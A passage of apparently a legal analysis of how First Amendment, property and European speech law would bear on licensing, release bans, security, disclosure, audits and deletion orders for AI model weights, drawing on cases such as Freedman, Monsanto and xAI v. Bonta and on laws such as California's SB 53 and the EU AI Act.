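Mark and Scher examine a licensing system modelled on the approval of aircraft, drugs and nuclear reactors. It could cover training, the release of weights and access through a company's servers. They expect the First Amendment to protect the algorithms that train and run a model, because engineers write, read and discuss them, but they don't expect it to protect the weights. If they are right, a licence for weights alone would not be open to challenge as a prior restraint, but one that also covered training code or research papers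 would be. They still advise legislators to assume a high level of First Amendment protection, and Vagle gives similar advice about licences for weights.

If the First Amendment does cover weights, Mark and Scher would treat the licence as an administrative prior restraint, which courts sometimes allow. The main precedent is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), about a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. They draw four safeguards from *Freedman* and later cases: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

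These safeguards suit films better than models. A censor can watch a film in two hours, but testers may need weeks to find out what a model can do, and a developer with a close rival could lose its market during that time. The Anthropic draft would require outside evaluators to report an imminent danger within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, but that deadline does not limit how long the assessment takes. On access to a court, Rozen (2026), in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, reports that the Senate negotiators were considering a role for federal judges.

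A content-neutral licence needs fewer procedural safeguards than a content-based one. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court upheld a permit rule for large gatherings in parks without requiring all the *Freedman* procedures. The city still needed standards definite enough for a court to check its decisions. A licence that officials could refuse whenever a model seemed "unacceptably dangerous" might not meet that requirement.

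A court order against one release would be harder to defend. In the Pentagon Papers case (1971), the government failed to stop newspapers from printing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart wrote that publication would have to cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. A release of weights cannot be undone, but the harm may come months later and through someone else's crime. Because the hypothetical ban requires an imminent threat, it would be easier to defend under Stewart's standard. It would also be much less useful, because a government could seldom prove that an attack would soon follow a release.

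The government initially won one such case, *United States v. Progressive* (1979), when a trial judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case after another publication printed similar information. Mark and Scher would put secrecy rules for AI research under this stricter doctrine, and they find no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones.

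The stricter doctrine may not cover the hypothetical ban itself. Mark and Scher define a classic prior restraint broadly enough to include a statute that prohibits publication. In *Alexander v. United States* (1993), however, the Supreme Court described prior restraints as administrative and judicial orders that forbid speech in advance. Under that definition, a law that only punishes publication is not a prior restraint until the government asks a judge to stop someone from publishing. A flat ban could then be easier to defend procedurally than a licence, even though a licence would allow more models to be released.

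### A licence before training

Requiring a licence to train a model would prevent dangerous weights from being created, and therefore from being stolen. If weights are pure speech, this requirement resembles a permit to write a book, and a court would almost certainly reject it. The government has a much better case if weights are partly functional, because training communicates nothing to anyone and uses chips and electricity on an industrial scale, and the government already regulates other industrial processes.

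A rule that blocks training before it starts would be hard to support with evidence, because nobody can test a model that does not exist yet. Officials would have to rely on the planned amount of computing, the developer's record and the abilities of earlier models. The TikTok decision lets Congress act on predictions, but a prediction about an untrained model is much weaker than evidence that the model is dangerous. A rule that allows training to start but requires tests at set points would be easier to defend.

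### Export controls and limits on hosting

Commerce could turn export control into a publication licence by removing the exemption for published weights. A developer cannot limit a file on an ordinary public website to Americans, so the change would restrict what people could read and use in the United States as well as abroad. A court should therefore treat the restriction like any other licence to publish. Sending a file to one foreign buyer is different. Mark and Scher cite *United States v. Alavi* (2008), in which an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software argued that code is speech, and the judge let the prosecution proceed.

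Export law is also a poor basis for a publication licence because Congress exempted most export decisions from the ordinary procedures for court review of agency action. A developer could still bring a constitutional claim, but the *Freedman* safeguards call for prompt judicial review of each refusal. If weights are only a device, the limits on court review are no more troubling than they are for machine tools.

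A narrower approach would forbid websites and cloud companies to distribute or run listed models, without restricting developers. MacCarthy argues that this would work better than critics expect, since most people get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on rented servers. He accepts that offshore services would remain a problem and proposes cooperation with China. His argument is strongest for very large models, because few criminals own the hardware to run one the size of Kimi K3. It is weaker for small models, which anyone can pass around and run on a laptop.

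A hosting ban burdens speech less than a publication ban, because a developer could still send the file directly to colleagues. It is also less effective, as the first LLaMA leak showed, but under intermediate scrutiny the government only has to show that it would achieve its aim less effectively without the rule. The government faces a greater risk from *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), in which the Supreme Court held that a Rhode Island commission had imposed an unconstitutional prior restraint by sending distributors lists of books it considered unsuitable for young people. An official list of models that hosts must drop looks rather similar if weights are speech, and it would need the same safeguards as a licence. If weights are a device, the list is more like an order to shops to stop selling a faulty heater.

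Some officials want to restrict models because they are Chinese. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) says these officials use nearly the same arguments that were made for the TikTok ban. The main argument, about data collection, does not apply to weights. TikTok collected data through an app that ByteDance controlled, whereas an American company can run Chinese weights on its own computers without sending anything to China.

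The government would have to rely more on the fear that a Chinese developer had trained its opinions into the model. In the TikTok case, the government also warned of hidden manipulation, and the Court avoided deciding whether that reason was content-based. Gorsuch pointed out that what some people call manipulation, others call "editorial discretion". The developer would have no First Amendment rights for what it does in China, but its American users would still have theirs. Evidence of a hidden function in the weights, such as one that inserts security holes into code, would give the government a much better reason.

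### What ownership adds

Copyright and trade-secret law help a developer keep its weights private, but they give the government no power to stop the developer from releasing them. A copyright owner can either refuse to license a work or give it away, and the holder of a trade secret can publish it. The state could prosecute a thief who posted stolen weights, but only because the developer had chosen to keep them secret.

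Ownership might give a developer an argument against the state. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution can require compensation when the government takes a trade secret. The argument would be weak against the hypothetical ban, because the ban leaves the secret intact and lets the developer earn money by running the model for customers.

### American rules on release

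Senate Bill 1047 came closest to the hypothetical ban. The final version dropped the certification that Salib and his co-authors had discussed. It would have forbidden developers to release a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

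The bill therefore combined a size threshold with a danger test. Salib and his co-authors thought the earlier version would pass intermediate scrutiny even if no developer could make a particular model safe enough to release. They thought the state could lose if it rejected every safety certification unread or deliberately set a standard that nobody could meet. The final version might have been more vulnerable to a vagueness challenge, since developers would have had to guess which risks a court would later call unreasonable.

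No current state law aimed at the largest AI developers bars releasing weights as such. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require some combination of published safety plans, incident reports and audits. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that forbade deploying a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with the governor removed that rule. In *Supporting Openness & Safety*, Slater (2026) describes how open-source developers persuaded California legislators to change bills that assumed one company would control a product after its release.

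In 2024, NTIA declined to recommend federal restrictions on open weights. It wanted the government to collect evidence about risks and benefits first, and it did not rule out restrictions later. A developer challenging a ban today could cite that conclusion, but it would help little against good evidence about the risks of a much stronger model.

### The European power to recall a model

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it, where this is necessary and appropriate. No American agency has this power. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's power to impose these fines took effect in August 2026.

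The Act also exempts open models from some duties. A provider does not have to prepare technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on its model if it releases the model under a licence that lets people use, modify and share it, and publishes the weights and information about the architecture and use. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this category if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the former US entry 4E091.

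The Commission can therefore restrict or recall the most capable models even if their weights are open. But a recall is poorly suited to open weights, because a provider cannot retrieve or disable a file on someone else's computer. Restricting availability is more useful if the Commission acts before the release. It may have time, because a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will be reached, which can happen before training ends.

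### How European speech law weighs the question

A developer fighting such an order would rely on the right to freedom of expression in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. EU judges interpret that right in line with Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds Britain. Article 10 protects the freedom to receive and impart information but permits restrictions that are based in law and necessary in a democratic society for purposes such as national security, public safety or health.

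European judges ask whether the state has interfered with expression and then whether the interference is proportionate to its purpose, without first choosing between strict, intermediate and rational-basis review. Claimants can also show more easily that the right to free expression applies. In *Autronic v. Switzerland* (1990), a company wanted to use a satellite dish to show a Soviet television broadcast at a trade fair. The European Court of Human Rights held that Article 10 covers the means of transmitting and receiving information as well as its content.

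A developer in Europe could probably have a free-expression claim considered without proving that weights are speech, because a limit on weights restricts a means of receiving information. The government would also have more room to justify its rule, particularly for a commercial release, where the Court gives national authorities more discretion. The Court would consider whether the threshold regulates content or function when judging proportionality, but the answer would not determine which test applies.

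The European Court of Human Rights also permits prior restraints, but examines them with great care. *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991) concerned British court orders that stopped two newspapers from reporting the contents of *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir. The Court accepted the orders for the period before the book was published in the United States, but held that keeping them in place afterwards violated Article 10 because the information was no longer secret.

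A developer would cite *Spycatcher* if a European government banned weights that people could already download from an American or Chinese site. The government would have a better answer than Britain had. Someone who has heard about a model still needs the file to run it, and for a large model a data centre as well, so a ban on local hosting could still reduce the number of people who can run it.

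## Which security, disclosure and deletion rules each classification allows

State laws on the largest AI developers let each company decide whether to release its weights, but regulate how it secures them, what it tells the public and who checks its claims. Regulators and courts can also order a company to delete a model.

### Guarding unreleased weights

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a model weight as a numerical parameter that training adjusts and that helps determine how a model turns inputs into outputs. This definition does not depend on whether weights are speech or anyone's property.

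A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers how it secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The law sets no minimum level of security, so each developer writes its own standard. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each failure to follow that standard. A developer that finds its standard too expensive can lower it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

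A developer has less commercial reason to guard an old model's weights, but the weights may still be useful to someone planning a cyberattack. A security duty requires the developer to keep protecting them, much as a law on storing explosives applies even to stock the owner no longer expects to sell.

Classifying weights as speech would create little difficulty for SB 53's security duty, which concerns unauthorised transfers of unreleased weights and leaves the developer free to release them at any time. The duty differs from Minnesota's tax on paper and ink, which a developer might cite to argue that SB 53 also singles out a few large companies. The tax made publishing more expensive, while the duty covers only weights that the developer has chosen not to publish. A court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny at most, because the state's interest in preventing theft is unrelated to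 any message. A rule that no outsider may ever hold the weights would be different, because it would amount to a release ban.

Nobody has a free-speech right to break into a server. Someone who receives a stolen file and posts it has a slightly better argument, because in *Bartnicki* the Supreme Court protected a radio host who played an illegally recorded call that he had not helped record. That protection depended on the conversation's public importance, and it would not excuse the developer's poor security.

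### When the government makes a company speak

The First Amendment also limits the government's power to compel speech, so it affects disclosure rules however a court classifies weights. For example, a law requiring a carmaker to publish an essay about its brakes would compel speech, even though the brakes are not speech.

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests for such laws. Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. If the words are commercial speech, a court may instead apply intermediate scrutiny under *Central Hudson* (1980), which requires that the law directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. The *Zauderer* (1985) test is the easiest for the government to meet. It permits a compelled disclosure that is purely factual and uncontroversial, reasonably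 related to a substantial interest, and not unduly burdensome.

Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients would owe no fees if they lost. His advertisement did not mention that they might owe court costs, and the Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this. Most disclosure laws pass the test from his case, so companies try to show that it does not apply to them.

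*NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018) gave challengers to disclosure rules better arguments. California had required certain clinics that opposed abortion to post a notice about free or low-cost state services, including abortion. The Court refused to apply *Zauderer* because abortion is a controversial topic and the notice was about the state's services, not the clinics' own.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that made social media companies report how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The judges suggested that a state could require a company to disclose its existing moderation policies, but this law made companies address politically charged categories chosen by the state.

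A controversy can be scientific as well as political. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have struck down warnings about the cancer risks of acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about those risks. A developer could likewise argue that scientists disagree about catastrophic risks from AI.

### Facts and forecasts

The closest appellate ruling so far concerns greenhouse gases. On 9 November 2026 the Ninth Circuit considered two California laws on climate reporting and decided which parts probably violated the First Amendment. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) describes how the judges divided them, and each part has a rough equivalent for AI models:

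| What a company must report | The Ninth Circuit's preliminary view | Rough equivalent for an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from its own operations and the energy it buys | Commercial speech, and probably constitutional | Release date, intended uses, results of tests |
| Emissions of suppliers and customers | Probably fails strict scrutiny | Harm done by people who downloaded the weights |
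| Forecasts of how climate change may affect the business | Probably fails strict scrutiny | Forecasts of catastrophic risk |

One provision of SB 53 requires every developer above the computing threshold to publish a new model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions before or when deploying it. Deployment includes letting others copy or modify a model, so an open release also triggers this duty. California should have little trouble defending this requirement, because it covers facts about a company's own product.

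Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. This duty is harder to classify because test results are facts, but concluding from them that a model is unlikely to help kill more than 50 people requires a prediction. The climate judges objected to requiring subjective judgements on a contested subject within a state-prescribed framework, and SB 53 does define which risks count as catastrophic.

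California has some good replies. Each developer chooses its own thresholds and methods, so much of what it publishes is the kind of existing policy that the court in *X Corp.* suggested a state could require a company to disclose. Preventing mass deaths is also a stronger interest than informing investors. The judges in the climate case thought California could have encouraged voluntary reporting instead, but in SB 53 the legislature found that major AI developers already published safety frameworks and not all of their reporting was consistent and sufficient. A court would still want evidence for that finding.

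The classification of weights matters most when a rule requires a risk summary. The summary looks like product safety information if weights are a device, but if they are speech, the rule looks more like making a publisher explain what is harmful in its own books. The Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made online services report on the risk that children would see harmful content, because it required them to give opinions on that content.

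SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This ban is fairly safe from a First Amendment challenge when a company is promoting its model, since the Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech. If a court struck down the risk summary requirement, the rest of SB 53 could probably stay in force, because the statute says its parts are severable.

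### Incident reports and the RAISE Act

Under SB 53 a developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish only anonymised, combined information about them.

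This design reduces the free-speech problem because a report describes something that has already happened and goes to officials. It also avoids the difficulty with suppliers' emissions, since a developer reports what it discovers and does not have to investigate everyone who downloaded its model. An account of a security breach is mostly factual, which matters because confidentiality alone would not protect a law that demanded opinions.

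However, the definition of an incident leaves a large gap because it covers unauthorised access to weights, or their theft, only if death or bodily injury results. If a foreign intelligence service steals a company's weights and nobody has been hurt, the company has no duty to report the theft under this provision, although that is when a warning would be most useful. Classifying weights as speech or as a trade secret did not require California to leave this out, because a confidential report of a theft reveals nothing about the weights' values.

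New York's RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027, follows the same general approach but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. An earlier version would have given the public a redacted safety plan and let the state attorney general see the full one, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In the final version, a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives developers' reports.

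The Second Circuit might also be more receptive to New York's law. It does not have to follow the Ninth Circuit, and in 2001 it upheld a Vermont rule that made manufacturers label lamps containing mercury. It applied a lenient test based on *Zauderer* even though Vermont's aim was to reduce pollution, not to correct a misleading advertisement. A summary of catastrophic risk is much less straightforward than a "contains mercury" label, so New York could still lose on that part.

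### When disclosure takes property

Trade-secret owners can also object to disclosure under the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. Under *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, that property can include a trade secret. Publishing the secret destroys the owner's right to exclude others, which is most of the property interest.

Monsanto gave the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to get permission to sell pesticides. Whether disclosing the data was a taking depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted it. Between 1972 and 1978 the statute guaranteed that trade secrets would be kept confidential, so disclosing data submitted in those years could be a taking. The Court found no taking for data submitted after Congress changed the statute in 1978, because Monsanto knew the agency might disclose it and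 submitted it anyway in return for permission to sell. It also found none for data submitted before 1972, when the statute did not guarantee confidentiality. If there was a taking, Monsanto could claim money but could not stop the disclosure.

In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit rejected a possible reading of *Monsanto*, that a government only has to warn companies in advance. Massachusetts had ordered tobacco companies to list the ingredients of each brand by weight, and the state could publish the lists if that might protect public health. The lead opinion reasoned that the companies got only permission to keep selling a lawful product in return. The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins. It said that selling produce is not a special benefit that the government can trade for someone's property, and it described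 *Monsanto* as a case about hazardous substances and information on their hazards.

A developer would compare selling a chatbot to selling raisins, while the state would compare a model that can help design a pathogen to a pesticide. Either comparison could be right, depending on what the state demands. *Monsanto* gives reasonable support to requiring a developer to publish its safety test results. It gives much less support to requiring publication of the weights, because the file contains far more than hazard information and publishing it would destroy the whole secret.

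### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

xAI has raised both the speech objection and the property objection against another California law, AB 2013. The law makes developers of generative AI post a high-level summary of their training data. It lists twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, and whether they include copyrighted material or personal information. It does not require anyone to publish weights, but a ruling on it could affect SB 53 as well.

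xAI sued on 29 December 2025 and posted a limited summary the next day. It argued that a fuller one would reveal trade secrets, and that the law compelled speech and was too vague. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued.

The property claim failed because xAI had described its secrets too generally. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that the complaint discussed what AI companies might hide but did not allege that xAI's own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. Bernal accepted that datasets could be trade secrets in principle. Mondaq's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted summaries "without apparent difficulty", which probably weakened xAI's case.

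The law applies retroactively to models released since 2022, whose developers had no warning that they would have to describe their data. Under *Monsanto*, that lack of warning helps the developers' case but does not decide it. Monsanto got nothing for the data it submitted before 1972, but it had given those data to the government voluntarily. A developer that never gave its list of sources to anyone had more reason than Monsanto did to expect that the information would stay private.

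Bernal found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between models. Extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) show that he rejected xAI's argument that California wanted to influence what its models say. He was inclined to see the disclosures as factual, but applied *Central Hudson* rather than *Zauderer* because the Supreme Court has seldom used *Zauderer* outside cases on misleading advertising. Although California won, he wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing".

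xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit heard argument on 18 November. California says that it wants only general facts about a product, while xAI says that even a partial list of sources could tell rivals what data to collect. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where the power to demand information would end. The court had published no decision by 28 November. The trial judge has paused the rest of the case, and developers must still post their summaries.

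The climate ruling, issued nine days before the argument, seems to help California more than xAI, because a summary of a developer's own training data resembles a report of a company's own emissions and requires no forecast. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, also supports relaxed review of laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). If xAI nevertheless persuades the judges to apply strict scrutiny to these summaries, the requirement for risk assessments under SB 53 would be very hard to defend.

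### Redaction and confidential audits

A state can avoid most of the property problem by not publishing the secret. SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns permit. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

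When a company chooses what to redact, readers can't tell whether a hidden passage was a trade secret or just embarrassing, so someone independent has to see the original.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, which neither California nor New York does (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A first violation can cost up to $1 million, and later ones up to $3 million.

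A confidential audit leaves the secret intact, so the developer loses very little property, but it might still argue that the state has taken its right to keep strangers out. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California took property when it made farms admit union organisers, but said that government health and safety inspections would generally not be takings. An audit of safety measures fits that exception fairly well, although the auditor in Illinois comes from a private firm.

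The audit can also be done without making another copy of the weights. An auditor could work on the developer's own machines, test the model before and after trying to remove its guardrails, and leave with only the results. Each extra copy increases the risk of theft, so a law that required developers to send their weights to several auditors would undermine its own security rules.

Classifying weights as speech would matter if the auditor could block a release, because the audit would then work like a film censor's licence. An annual check on whether a company follows its own safety plan raises a much weaker free-speech objection. Copyright would hardly matter, because a law that requires an audit can also require the developer to permit any copying the auditor needs. The more practical worry is that the developer chooses and pays its auditor, as companies do for financial audits, and an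 auditor who wants next year's contract may be reluctant to report a serious failure.

Employees can report some dangers and legal violations even when a company's weights are trade secrets. SB 53 forbids contracts that stop safety staff from telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Federal trade-secret law also protects anyone who reveals a secret in confidence to a government official or lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. Neither rule lets an employee post the weights online.

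### Deleting a model

The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer-protection law, has made companies delete models built from data they should not have had. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo-storage app, which it had accused of misleading users about facial recognition and keeping the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The order required Everalbum to delete those photos and the facial-recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

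Deleting only the photos would have left the company with much of their benefit. In the toy unit, for example, all four rows of the training table helped set the three numbers, so erasing one number can't remove one row's influence. The reliable remedy is to retrain without that row.

Section 503 of the Copyright Act lets a court that finds infringement order the destruction of infringing copies and of the moulds, master recordings and "other articles" that people can use to reproduce them. A novelist could therefore ask a court to destroy a model's weights even if they are not a copy of her book, by arguing that they are an article for making copies. But the court has discretion, and if the model has memorised one novel among millions of texts, a judge may well prefer damages or an effective filter to destroying the whole model.

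The commission has to show that a company broke consumer-protection law, for instance by deceiving people about their data, and its orders can cover a model even if nobody can extract a photograph from it. A copyright owner, by contrast, has to connect the weights to infringing copies but doesn't have to show that anyone deceived the public. The commission's orders have mostly come from settlements, so courts have had few opportunities to decide how far its power extends.

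Classifying weights as speech would not make them immune from deletion orders. In *Alexander v. United States* (1993), a jury had convicted the owner of an adult-entertainment business over seven obscene items, and he had to forfeit the entire business, including books and films that were not obscene. The Supreme Court rejected his First Amendment challenge because the forfeiture punished past crimes and did not depend on what the other books and films said. An order to delete a model because its developer collected data unlawfully would be easier to defend than an order to delete it because of the opinions in its output.

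A deletion order cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. A court order generally binds only the parties to the case, their employees and agents, and anyone who knowingly helps them disobey it, so it would not bind a stranger who downloaded the file last year. To sue the downloaders, a copyright owner would first have to find them, and many would be abroad. A deletion order works best while a company still holds the only copies, and the same is true of a trade-secret order against a thief.

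| Rule | If weights are speech | If weights are a copyrighted work | If weights are a trade secret | If weights are a device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security duties | Little obstacle while the developer remains free to release | No obstacle | Supports the duty | Supports the duty |
| Disclosure and incident reports | Facts are easier to require than opinions about risk | No obstacle | Needs redaction or confidential filing | Helps the state defend reports as product information |
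| Audits and access | Little obstacle unless the auditor can stop a release | The law can require permission to copy | Needs confidentiality; publication may be a taking | Resembles a safety inspection |
| Deletion | Possible for unlawful conduct, very hard for opinions | Possible if the weights contain or can reproduce infringing copies | Mainly useful against a thief | Needs a law that authorises it |
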